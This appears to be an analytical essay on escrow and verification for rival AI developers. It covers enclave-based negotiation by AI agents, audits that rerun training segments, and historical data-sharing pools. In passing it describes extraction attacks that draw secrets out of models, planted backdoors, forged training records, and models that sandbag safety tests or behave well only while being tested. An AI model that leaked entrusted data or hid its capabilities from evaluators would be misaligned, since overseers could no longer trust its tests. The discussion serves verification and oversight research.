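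| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60× | 3.9× |

A factor between 1.4 and 1.8 seems a reasonable working figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, which would make four months of progress worth a factor of 1.6. Faster progress makes a four-month lead more valuable, but any one insight then keeps its holder ahead for less time. At sixfold a year, the insight that saves a fifth would put A only about six weeks ahead.

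The value also depends on who receives the insight. An earlier study led by Ho estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where that gain came from by training small models with and without well-known improvements. Most single changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Together the changes improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

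Most of the historical gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The team estimates by extrapolation that these changes account for 88% of the gain it could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even in the team's small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became more demanding.

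The value of an insight therefore depends on who receives it. B might gain little from A's insight if B already has a method that achieves some of the same gains, or if B trains much smaller models than A. The only good way to measure its value to B is to test it on B's own system.

### Arrow's paradox

But B cannot try the insight without learning it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has no reason to pay for it. The seller expects this and doesn't reveal the information, so both lose a deal that would have helped them.

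*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains why the law only partly solves the problem. An inventor can ask for a non-disclosure agreement, but then has to discover any misuse, prove it and win in court. The paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups by Dushnitsky and Shaver, which found that many deals with corporate investors never form because the founder fears imitation. Rival states would have even less use for such a contract, since neither is likely to accept the other's courts.

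Their alternative is to have AI agents negotiate inside protected hardware, called an enclave. A and B each give instructions to an agent, and B also gives its agent a spending limit. A's agent shows the whole insight to B's agent, which examines it and makes an offer. If both accept, the enclave releases the insight to B and the money to A at the same moment. If either refuses, or time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

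People couldn't make this deal face to face, because nobody can prove they have forgotten something. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that software could also keep a hidden copy unless technology prevents it, so the agents have to run in an enclave.

The model behind the proposal is fairly simple. Let ω be the value of A's insight if B invests in it, and αω what A could earn from it alone, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose A reveals a part worth d. If B pays a price P, the two sides receive:

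- A: P + α(ω − d)
- B: d − P

If B uses the part without paying, they receive:

- A: α(ω − d)
- B: d

B is better off by P if it doesn't pay. A therefore reveals nothing, earns αω alone, and B gets nothing.

The enclave removes B's option to take the insight for free. The agents then give each side what it would have had without a deal, plus half the gain from the deal. A's share of the total value is θ = (1 + α)/2, and the price is θω. For example, suppose the insight is worth $100 million with B's help and $40 million without it. Then α is 0.4 and θ is 0.7, so B pays $70 million and keeps $30 million. Both do better than they would without the enclave, and A has no reason to hold anything back.

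This model fits an inventor who needs an investor better than it fits two rivals. Because α cannot be more than 1, a deal never destroys value. But A's insight might be worth more to A while B lacks it, and then no price would suit both. Rival states would also be more likely to swap insights than to buy them. Each agent would then have to value the other side's secret, and a mistake by either could make the swap fail.

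### How much can A safely reveal?

Protected hardware can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues also work out how valuable a secret it could hold. They split the secret among several enclave providers so that any k of them could put it back together. If k providers conspire to steal it, each gains ω/k. With probability q someone catches them, and each pays a penalty C. The theft isn't worthwhile if:

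(1 − q) × ω/k ≤ q × C

The largest secret that the arrangement can protect is therefore worth kCq/(1 − q).

Their example has five providers, any three of which could rebuild the secret. A single break-in has a 0.5% chance of detection, but they assume conspiracies are much easier to spot, which raises q to 4.4% for three providers. They estimate a provider would lose about $7.5 billion in future profits if customers stopped trusting it. This gives a limit of about $1 billion. If the insight is worth more, A should reveal only a part worth that much.

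The limit is very sensitive to these guesses. If a single break-in had a 0.1% chance of detection instead, the limit would fall to about $200 million, less than the saving from four months of insights on one $1 billion training run. The penalty is also commercial, and a government that controlled some of the enclaves wouldn't care much about lost cloud sales. Physical attacks on the hardware may leave no trace. So I would not rely on the $1 billion figure for rival states, but the formula shows that they would have to raise the chance of detection and the penalty for getting caught.

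The agents can also make mistakes. If B's agent accidentally offers too little, A's agent refuses and the only loss is the deal. If it offers too much, B's budget limits its loss. In one example, the most valuable possible insight is worth 1 and A's share θ is 0.6. B then expects to lose money once its agent's errors can reach 0.4 without a budget limit, or 0.6 with one.

Such errors would still make half of the deals fail, since an offer is as likely to be too low as too high. The model also assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the complexity of the invention. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, which would matter for algorithmic insights because even an expert can find it hard to predict whether a new training method will work at full scale.

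### Can the agents tell when it is safe to talk?

A's agent has to reveal the insight inside a genuine enclave and withhold it everywhere else. A language model cannot detect where it is running, so it has to rely on what someone tells it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to different kinds of evidence.

Each model played an inventor's agent and received the same request from a buyer for full technical details. Each was run five times on every combination of ten inventions and four situations, for a total of 2,000 runs across all models. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

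When the instructions said there was no enclave and messages might leak, the average score was 0.303. When they said the agent was inside an enclave, the average rose to 0.445. When the agent could also check the hardware's attestation and the check passed, the average rose only to 0.468. When the check failed, the average dropped to 0.091.

All ten models revealed less after a failed check than they did on the bare claim. A passed check increased disclosure in seven models and reduced it in three. Disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.75 to 0.22 for GPT-4o. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, AI players that could negotiate in such a zone formed fewer and weaker alliances than players without one.

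The agents in the main experiment ran on ordinary servers, and the attestation check returned a prepared answer. This saved money and let the scoring model read the replies, which a real enclave would have hidden. The agents were also instructed to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak, so a cautious reply didn't necessarily mean that an agent had failed to understand the evidence.

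The first situation should worry A most. The agents knew that their messages might leak and still gave away nearly a third of the secret on average. GPT-5.2 gave away 59% of it, and still revealed 44% after a failed check. Newer models may do better, but A doesn't need to let a language model decide whether revealing the insight is safe. Ordinary software can check the attestation before A's insight enters the enclave, and A can then tell its agent to reveal everything.

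### A model as the go-between

A and B could also give their secrets to one model that works for both. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues propose in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that a capable model could act as the trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must keep no memory of the exchange, its answers must not leave by any route other than the agreed output, and it must be good enough at the task for both sides to accept its judgement.

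One of their examples is close to A and B's problem. Research groups want to know whether they are working on the same question, but none wants to reveal its ideas. Each submits a list of projects to the model, which may answer only yes or no. As with the attack prompts, the projects have to be compared by meaning, so fingerprints wouldn't work.

The weakness is that nobody can prove the model is right. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether the colours on 1,000 small networks followed a simple rule, it was correct only 35% of the time. That model is now old, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. Gemini was more often able to write a correct program for the same check. This suggests using the model to judge meaning and ordinary code to handle anything with an exact rule.

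In September 2026, Duddu and He built a working version, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an H100 chip. In one test, several parties submitted private lists, and the model was supposed to reveal only the categories the lists had in common. Without extra protection, hostile questions extracted private entries in 49% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check the answers and rewrite any that leaked. This cut the rate to 2–4%. Accuracy hardly changed for two of the three models but fell from 0.78 to 0.64 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the third.

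Even a success rate of a few per cent is high if B can keep asking. At 3% per attempt, B would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts nearly half the time. The experiment also protected a list of specific words and names, whereas an algorithmic insight is an idea that can be expressed in many ways. Duddu and He did look for paraphrased leaks, but they used the same type of model that had checked the answers, so their search may have missed some of the same leaks as the original check.

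For a secret as valuable as a training method, limiting the model to a fixed set of answers seems much safer than letting it write freely and having a second model edit what it writes. If the model can only answer yes or no, it can still be wrong, but it cannot accidentally explain A's method to B.

### A trick that fits in one sentence

In 2022 DeepMind published the finding that, for a given amount of computing, developers should train smaller models on more data than they had been using. The finding fits in one sentence, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. Suppose A had discovered it and kept it secret.

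E would first have trouble measuring the insight's value. The new balance and the old one perform almost equally well in small training runs, and the difference appears only in larger ones. B's agent could therefore conclude from a small test that the insight was worthless. E would have to train models of several sizes and extrapolate, which would take more compute and leave the estimate open to dispute.

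E could then answer one agreed question, such as "Would this save B at least 30% on its next training run?" E shouldn't add that the method needs no new code or that it concerns data, because B might work out the rest with a few experiments. Even a "yes" would be of some use to B. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where news that a controlled chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

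E also couldn't let B benefit from the trick while keeping it secret from B. If E used it to train a model for B, B could see the model's size and the amount of data, which is the whole insight. A couldn't sell half of it to stay under the safe limit either, because the economic model assumes that a seller can divide an insight, and this one can't be divided. A would have to get its full price at once, because it couldn't stop B from passing the sentence on.

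It might be more useful to ask whether rivals A and B already have the same method. If they do, they can stop spending money on hiding it from each other. To stop B from padding its list of methods with guesses, the escrow should accept an entry only if the depositor can show training records in which it used the method before an agreed date.

### A large data-cleaning pipeline

A pipeline that turns raw web pages into good training data may contain tens of thousands of lines of code. No one could pass that on in a conversation, although the many engineers needed to work on it create more chances for a leak. The pipeline also has many parts, so A could sell B the filter for duplicate pages and keep the rest.

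E can test the pipeline without showing it to B. B deposits a sample of its own raw data, and E runs A's pipeline on it inside the clean room. E then trains two small models, one on the data cleaned by A's pipeline and one on the data cleaned by B's usual methods, and reports how much computing A's pipeline saved. B needs this comparison to see what the pipeline adds to its existing methods. E should round the result, perhaps to the nearest 10%, and limit how many samples B can submit. Otherwise B could send only legal documents, then only computer code, and learn where A's pipeline is strongest.

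E should also withhold the cleaned data from B until there is a deal. If B sent a million pages and got back the ones that A's pipeline kept, it could use them to train its own filter without paying for the original. The same risk applies if A later offers the pipeline as a paid service, so the price would have to reflect what B could learn from each batch.

### A safety method that also raises capability

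Suppose A finds a way of training on people's ratings that makes models refuse dangerous requests more reliably and follow instructions better. A's interests are harder to describe here than in the NDAI model, where A cares only about money. A might give away the safety benefit, since an accident with B's model could harm people in A's country too. But sharing the method would also help a competitor. Whether A should share it depends on how much it would improve the safety and the capability of B's model, which A can't find out alone because it doesn't have that model.

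E could measure how A's method affects both the safety and the capability of B's model. B deposits a copy of the model, and E tests it before and after applying the method. A and B agree on limits beforehand. For example, the method must cut dangerous answers by at least half and raise the score on a general test by no more than 2 points. E releases the method only if both conditions hold. Otherwise it reports only "no release", so that B doesn't learn which condition failed.

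B could cheat by depositing a model that already does unusually well on the general test, which would leave little room for improvement. E would have to confirm that the deposit is the model B actually uses. Once B has the method, E can't stop B from adapting it to get more capability and less safety.

E could instead keep the method and return only the improved model. B would then have one safer model but not the method for making another, although the new weights might reveal part of the technique. B would also be relying on a model that a rival's secret program had altered, so it would want to test the model for hidden behaviour before running it.

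## How could escrowed records show that an AI agreement is being kept?

Verifying an agreement is easier in one respect than sharing an insight, because B only has to learn whether A's account of its own work is true.

Suppose A and B agree that neither will carry out a training run above a certain size unless the resulting model passes agreed safety tests. B needs to know that A's declared runs happened as described and that the tests used the right models. B also needs to know that A hasn't carried out another large run in secret. Baker and colleagues likewise divide verification into declared and undeclared computing. Sealed records can settle most questions about declared computing, but they reveal little about computers that A never mentioned.

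### One check from start to finish

In March, A declares a large training run. While the model trains, A builds a sealed record:

1. At regular intervals, A saves everything it would need to restart the run from that point. As well as the weights, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, save the running averages that set the size of each update, the state of the random number generator and the run's place in the data. Leaving any of these out can change the result of a rerun.
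2. A adds a secret random number to each saved file and fingerprints the two together, so that B can't identify a file by fingerprinting guesses, as it could with the attack prompts.
3. A copies each fingerprint into the next record before fingerprinting that one. If A later changes a file from April, every fingerprint after it changes too.
4. When the run ends, A sends E the fingerprints and keeps the files. The last fingerprint is only a few dozen characters long, but it fixes the contents of the whole record.

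E chooses which segments to check only at this point, because if A knew the choice earlier, it could carry out those segments honestly and invent the rest. Neither side should be able to steer the choice, so A and B each pick a random number and exchange fingerprints of the numbers. They then reveal the numbers and add them on a dial, as in the incident count. The result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random.

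A takes the files for the chosen segments to a data centre that both sides trust. A computer there checks the files against the fingerprints. It then loads the state from the start of a segment, repeats the training steps on the same data and compares the result with the state that A saved at the end. B learns "matches" or "does not match", and the computer erases A's files.

The record also lets E check that the model A puts into use is the one E tested for safety. The last saved state is the finished model, so E can run the tests on that file and later check that the model in use has the same fingerprint. Developers usually train a model further after the main run, so the record has to cover that stage too.

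### How many segments should E check?

Let f be the share of segments that A falsified. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, so n random checks all miss the falsification with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching A at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If A falsified one segment in a thousand, 3,000 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. A working paper from MIRI, by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives these values:

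| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger data centre doesn't need more checks. E does slightly better than the formula if it never picks the same segment twice.

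The cost of checking depends on how often A saves its state. Suppose a $1 billion run has a million steps and A saves every 100 steps. E can only restart from a saved state, so there are 10,000 segments, and each costs about $100,000 to repeat. Checking 3,000 of them would cost $300 million. If A saved every 10 steps instead, checking the same number of segments would cost $30 million. For a model with a trillion parameters, the saved weights would then fill about 200 petabytes, or roughly €4 million of hard disks at the price in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The rest of the saved state would need more storage, but it still makes sense for A to save often.

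A rule that limits the size of a run needs far fewer checks. Say A has 200,000 chips, which provide 432 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, and the agreed limit is 20 million chip-hours. To hide a run of that size, A has to falsify the records of what those chips were doing. If each record covers the same amount of chip time, about 4.6% of the quarter's records must be false, and 64 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Spreading the run over a year would lower the share of false records in each quarter, but E would have four quarters to find one.

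Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A records what its chips did, E checks a sample of the entries, and both sides see whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run. Cankaya suggests an extra check on chips that A declares idle. E fills their memory with random numbers, then demands some of them back at short notice. If A is secretly keeping a model on a chip, the memory has no room for all the numbers, and A can't return the requested ones in time.

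Other rules can be broken with much smaller changes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. If A falsified one segment out of 100,000, then 3,000 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding it. *OPEN-1B* proposes that many independent auditors check single steps until they have covered the whole run. That suits a public model, but checking a rival's secret run this way would need a very large trusted data centre.

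The formula also assumes that A can't predict the draw. *SciCheck* saves storage by drawing segments after each pass through the training data, so the developer can delete the rest. But if E fixes the number of draws in advance, A knows when the last one has passed and can cheat from then on.

The other assumption is that E recognises every false segment it reruns. If E recognised only half of them, 3,000 checks would catch A 78% of the time instead of 95%. Missed segments are a realistic worry. *SciCheck* notes that researchers have forged records that passed an earlier scheme, called proof-of-learning, using less computing than honest training requires.

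### When an honest rerun doesn't match

Even if A is honest, repeating a segment may give a slightly different answer, because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it starts at 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so the last digits vary, and these differences grow over many training steps.

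One solution is to allow for small differences. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee rerun random parts of a training run and accept any result within an agreed boundary. A loose boundary gives A room to cheat, but tightening it produces false alarms. If an honest segment fails once in 10,000 times, 3,000 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya notes that an agreement would soon collapse if B treated every fault as a violation. But the checks would not deter cheating if A could dismiss every failure as a fault. The two sides would have to agree in advance how much more A must reveal after each failure.

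The alternative is to make the rerun exact. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did this with Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that they trained on 48 chips over 29.5 days.

 

Forcing every calculation into a fixed order let anyone repeat any step on a different type of chip and get exactly the same result. It also made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software.

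The slowdown may not be that large for rivals. Most of it comes from making different kinds of hardware produce identical results, and A and B could avoid this by equipping the trusted data centre with the same chips that A uses. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system behind DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, already gives exactly repeatable results from end to end. The slowdown is also shrinking for finished models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a first method for exactly repeatable answers that reduced a system's output by about 61.5%, and a later version that reduced it by about 34%.

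### What researchers have tested

Two prototypes from 2026 implement most of the procedure. Xia, Xu and Wang tested theirs on fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model. They exactly repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a random audit of a 7-billion-parameter model, the system detected a false report about the size of an update. Checks aimed at particular steps also detected false error figures and skipped updates.

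Checking suspicious-looking steps more often cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheating involved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In another test, the cheating consisted of skipped updates, which looked normal, and the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. A writes its own records and can make false ones look ordinary, so B should mainly choose which steps to check at random.

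In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a system that fingerprints every update to a model and reruns about 1% of the updates during training. The models had 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. It caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model.

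The reruns happen on the developer's own machines, controlled by a scrambled program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot reverse-engineer. That may be good enough for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research models. But a state would have the time and experts to attack the program, so B would want the reruns done elsewhere. The tests also used models far smaller than frontier models, which train on many thousands of chips.

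### Four designs for a complete system

The best-known designs differ mainly in how much new equipment they need and where A's secrets go. In the Oxford design, described by Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), special-purpose hardware in A's data centres would record what the chips do. A separate data centre that both sides have verified would analyse the records without revealing them. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

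Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough alone. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Many of the technical parts don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using AI chips to attest to their own work needs more research before governments could rely on it.

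Scher and Thiergart would begin with inspectors who count chips and install cameras, which states could do immediately. Rerunning A's work would require a mutually trusted data centre, which they call "a tall order", so they also look for ways to avoid it. One is to limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

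Cankaya's design works without a chip that both sides trust. B's devices sit on the cables into A's data centre and fingerprint everything that passes. They send out only the fingerprints, and a simple glass splitter gives A a copy of whatever they send, so A can check it for hidden messages.

When B challenges some of the fingerprints, A feeds the matching files into a small sealed room in A's building. The room holds three separate computer systems, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. An answer leaves the room only if all three systems agree on it. The powerful machines that repeat A's work receive the inputs but not the result that A claimed, so a compromised machine can't copy the expected answer.

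| Design | What A would deposit | Where the check happens | What stays secret | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Records from hardware in its data centres | A data centre that both sides have verified | The content of the computing | A few years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Evidence of the models, data and code it used | Small trusted clusters | The models, data and code | Staff-based layers first; technical layers need major research |
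| Scher and Thiergart | A register of what its chips did | A mutually trusted data centre, for a sample | The content of the sampled work | Inspections immediately; most other methods take years |
| Cankaya | Fingerprints of its network traffic | A sealed room in A's own building | Everything except the fingerprints and the verdict | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost, installed in weeks or months |

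Cankaya's figures are targets for the design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* comes closest to an estimate, saying that a small team of engineers should need a few months to build a demonstration device. Two hostile states would need much more before they trusted such a system. They would still have to attack it themselves, guard the buildings and look for other routes by which data could escape, such as radio signals or power lines. This work seems more likely to take years than months, even if most of the parts are already on sale.

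Random sampling could also make zero-knowledge proofs practical, which would remove the need for the sealed room. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof succeeded, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the model's answers violated the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. These figures apply to running a model, and training is harder to prove.

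### Chips that A never declared

A could declare one data centre honestly and train the forbidden model in another. Sampling can't detect this, because the hidden site produces no records to sample. A hidden site with only 20,000 chips, a tenth of the number in the declared data centre, would reach the limit of 20 million chip-hours in about six weeks.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to their destinations. Chips that A bought before the agreement or smuggled in afterwards are harder to find. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds spot checks on sales records, satellite images and electricity data. It also raises the possibility of inspecting every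 aluminium smelter, in case a state has secretly turned one into a data centre.

A could also divide a training run among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this would lose little efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests combining chip tracking with whistleblowers, financial intelligence and short-notice inspections like those the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites. Finding one site could expose the rest of the network. No single method would stop a determined state, but the paper argues that together they could reveal a secret programme.

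Hidden chips are probably the biggest weakness in any agreement on training runs, and an escrow can do little about them. B would have to estimate from other evidence how many chips A might be hiding, and the agreed limit would have to leave room for error. Some hiding places have had little study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether other states could detect a data centre on the seabed, and examines heat, sound and visual surveillance as ways to do so.

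### Tests that A or its model has gamed

A rerun can show that A did what it declared, but the declared work may itself have been dishonest. If A trains its model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, and records every step truthfully, all the segments will match. E therefore has to examine the data and code as well as repeat the calculations. Cankaya suggests that AI models could examine the files inside the sealed room and report only a verdict, though they would have to resist any instructions A had hidden there.

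A might also train the model on the test questions. A checker can use the records from Liu and Sharma's system to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. This would catch an exact copy of a question but not a reworded version, which would have a different fingerprint.

A model that recognises a test and behaves well only until the test ends is harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still young, so some properties may be impossible to verify even with perfect security. Sealed records offer a partial answer, because E could run the tests on versions of the model that A saved partway through training. If a dangerous ability suddenly disappeared near the end of training, A might have removed it or taught the model to hide it, and the data from those steps could help E tell which.

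E could also reopen the record years later, when better tests exist. Cankaya argues that this makes cheating riskier, because A has to evade tests that nobody has invented yet. But the model may have been in use for years by then, so later testing is better at deterring A than at preventing harm.

### Research that leaves little trace

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. A ban on a certain kind of research would be much harder to verify, since early experiments may need only a few chips and the result may fit in one sentence.

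Such research also weakens rules that limit the size of training runs. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then in two years a developer could use 2.5 million chip-hours to match a model that takes 20 million to train today. The limit would have to fall accordingly. A hidden run of the new size would take up about 0.6% of A's chip time in a quarter, so E would need about 517 checks instead of 64. A would also need far fewer hidden chips to break the rule.

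The main proposals for checking research itself rely on information from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of rule. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A banned experiment might involve only five engineers, far fewer than a large training run.

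Sealed records could still help an employee who comes forward. If A regularly deposited fingerprints of its experiment logs, E could demand the logs for the dates in the complaint, and A could not alter them without being detected. But A would have little reason to log a banned experiment, so the case might rest mostly on the employee's word.

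## What have earlier pools of rivals' secrets achieved?

Nobody has built one of these systems for AI at full scale, but rivals in other fields have pooled sensitive information for decades. Six cases come closest to what A and B would need.

| Case | What goes in | Who holds it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines (ASIAS) | Flight-recorder data and crews' reports of their own mistakes | MITRE, a nonprofit | Industry averages and safety studies |
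| Satellite operators (Space Data Association) | Orbits and planned manoeuvres | A contractor working for the operators' own association | Warnings of close approaches |
| Ten drug companies (MELLODDY) | Updates to a joint model | Each company keeps its own data | Better predictions for each company |
| Nuclear test ban (International Data Centre) | Readings from monitoring stations | The treaty organisation in Vienna | All the readings, to every member state |
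| Warhead inspection (information barriers) | A radiation measurement of a closed container | A sealed instrument | Yes or no |
| Huawei in Britain | Source code for telecoms equipment | A Huawei-owned centre under British oversight | Findings for the government and phone companies |

### Airlines: a pool that missed a warning

An airline knows about the near-accidents on its own flights, but some patterns appear only in data from many airlines. In 2007 US airlines began to pool their data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). Each airline removes the names of its crew and company before sending any data to MITRE, which runs a research centre for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. A board of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies approves every analysis. Airlines can compare their record with the average for similar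 airlines.

The rule in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using flight data from an approved programme to take action against an airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts.

Seven airlines joined the pool at the start, by ASIAS's own account. Six years later, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General counted 44 in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). Those airlines carried out 95% of the country's commercial airline operations, and the pool had access to more than 136,000 crew reports and data from over 9 million flights.

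It is harder to say how much safer this made flying. MITRE writes that the programme is credited with dramatically improving US airline safety. But in autumn 2007, when ASIAS was only starting, the industry's safety team had already reported an 83% fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents. Over the next six years the team identified 76 safety measures, 5 of which came from the pool's confidential data. There have been clear local successes since. At Denver, for example, ASIAS data helped show that aircraft approaching two parallel runways were setting off each other's collision alarms, and in 2022, after about a decade, the airport adopted an angled approach to one of the runways.

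Confidentiality also kept the FAA's own safety inspectors from seeing trends in the data, although 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS told the DOT Office of Inspector General that such trends would improve their work. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still lacked access eight years later and that the FAA had no robust way to prioritize requests for analysis. MITRE also depended on what the airlines sent. One airline captured only 60–75% of its monthly flight data because it had too few mechanics to download the rest, and MITRE could only ask for more.

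The worst failure came on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The pool already held 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, filed between February 2020 and October 2024. Position data showed helicopters and aeroplanes passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. The National Transportation Safety Board found in its final report that ASIAS had access to that position data but was not actively monitoring it (NTSB (2026)).

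The army did not take part in ASIAS. The airline did, but it could not see the position data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures after it found out. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that a close encounter had no standard definition, and that ASIAS's first estimates after the crash conflicted with later ones.

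A better pool might still not have prevented the collision. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor, but puts much of the blame on the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on recommendations. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving the route years earlier.

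E could easily make the same mistake as ASIAS. If it runs only the analyses that A and B request, a dangerous pattern could go unnoticed in their incident reports for years. E should run some checks all the time, and A and B should agree beforehand on what result would oblige E to warn them both. Each would also need to name someone with the authority to act on the warning.

### Satellites: sharing plans that a telescope can't see

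When two satellites collide, the debris threatens every other operator's satellites in nearby orbits. In February 2009 a working Iridium satellite hit a dead Russian one, leaving 1,786 pieces large enough to track. The next year, Kelso calculated in *How the Space Data Center Is Improving Safety of Space Operations* that debris from this collision and from a 2007 Chinese weapons test accounted for 66% of the close approaches that Iridium's satellites then faced.

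Outside tracking works reasonably well for debris, but it detects a working satellite's manoeuvres only after they have happened. The operator knows about them in advance, and its own estimate of the orbit is often about ten times as accurate. An operator has to worry about anything that enters the volume of space where its satellite might be. If the error is ten times smaller in each of three directions, that volume is 1,000 times smaller, and there are far fewer false collision warnings.

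The competing satellite operators Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES founded the Space Data Association in late 2009. Members deposit their orbits, planned manoeuvres and contact details. The association's data centre checks for close approaches every six hours and warns the operators involved. Alerts contain only the data needed for safety, according to Space Data Association's *Who are the SDA* (2026). *Space Data Association* (Chan, 2024) describes legal agreements that let the association enforce limits on what members do with each other's data. The 32 operators taking part at that time ran 51% of the active satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

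The best measurement of the benefit comes from a trial for the US Commerce Department in the winter of 2022–23. Nine operators contributed tracking data and planned manoeuvres, which the association's contractor combined with observations from its own telescopes. Oltrogge, Chan and colleagues (2024) report in *Deep Operator and SSA Collaboration for Space Sustainability* that this typically made position estimates in geostationary orbit seven times as accurate. Several of them worked for the contractor, so they had an interest in a good result. The trial measured the accuracy of positions, and it is unclear how many collisions the improvement would prevent.

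Setup was slow, even for companies used to sharing. Operators needed more than the expected 30 days to get approval and automate their transfers. The trial started on 5 December, but most data didn't begin to flow until early to mid-January.

Other problems have lasted longer. Oltrogge (2024) reports in *SDA Contributions to SSA and Space Flight Safety* that operators' own files mostly lack error estimates, and that some are biased or out of date. He also notes that some large Chinese constellations neither share their data nor use other operators' data. A missing member does more damage here than in ASIAS, where an average over 43 airlines is nearly as good as one over 44. If operator B stays out of the satellite pool, nobody can tell operator A where B's satellite is about to move.

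### Drug companies: small gains from real trade secrets

MELLODDY is a better guide to sharing algorithmic insights than the airline and satellite pools, because drug companies compete on their compounds, while airlines don't compete on their near misses or satellite operators on their orbits.

Ten companies jointly trained a model to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. They used federated learning, so each company's data stayed on its own computers. The project covered more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

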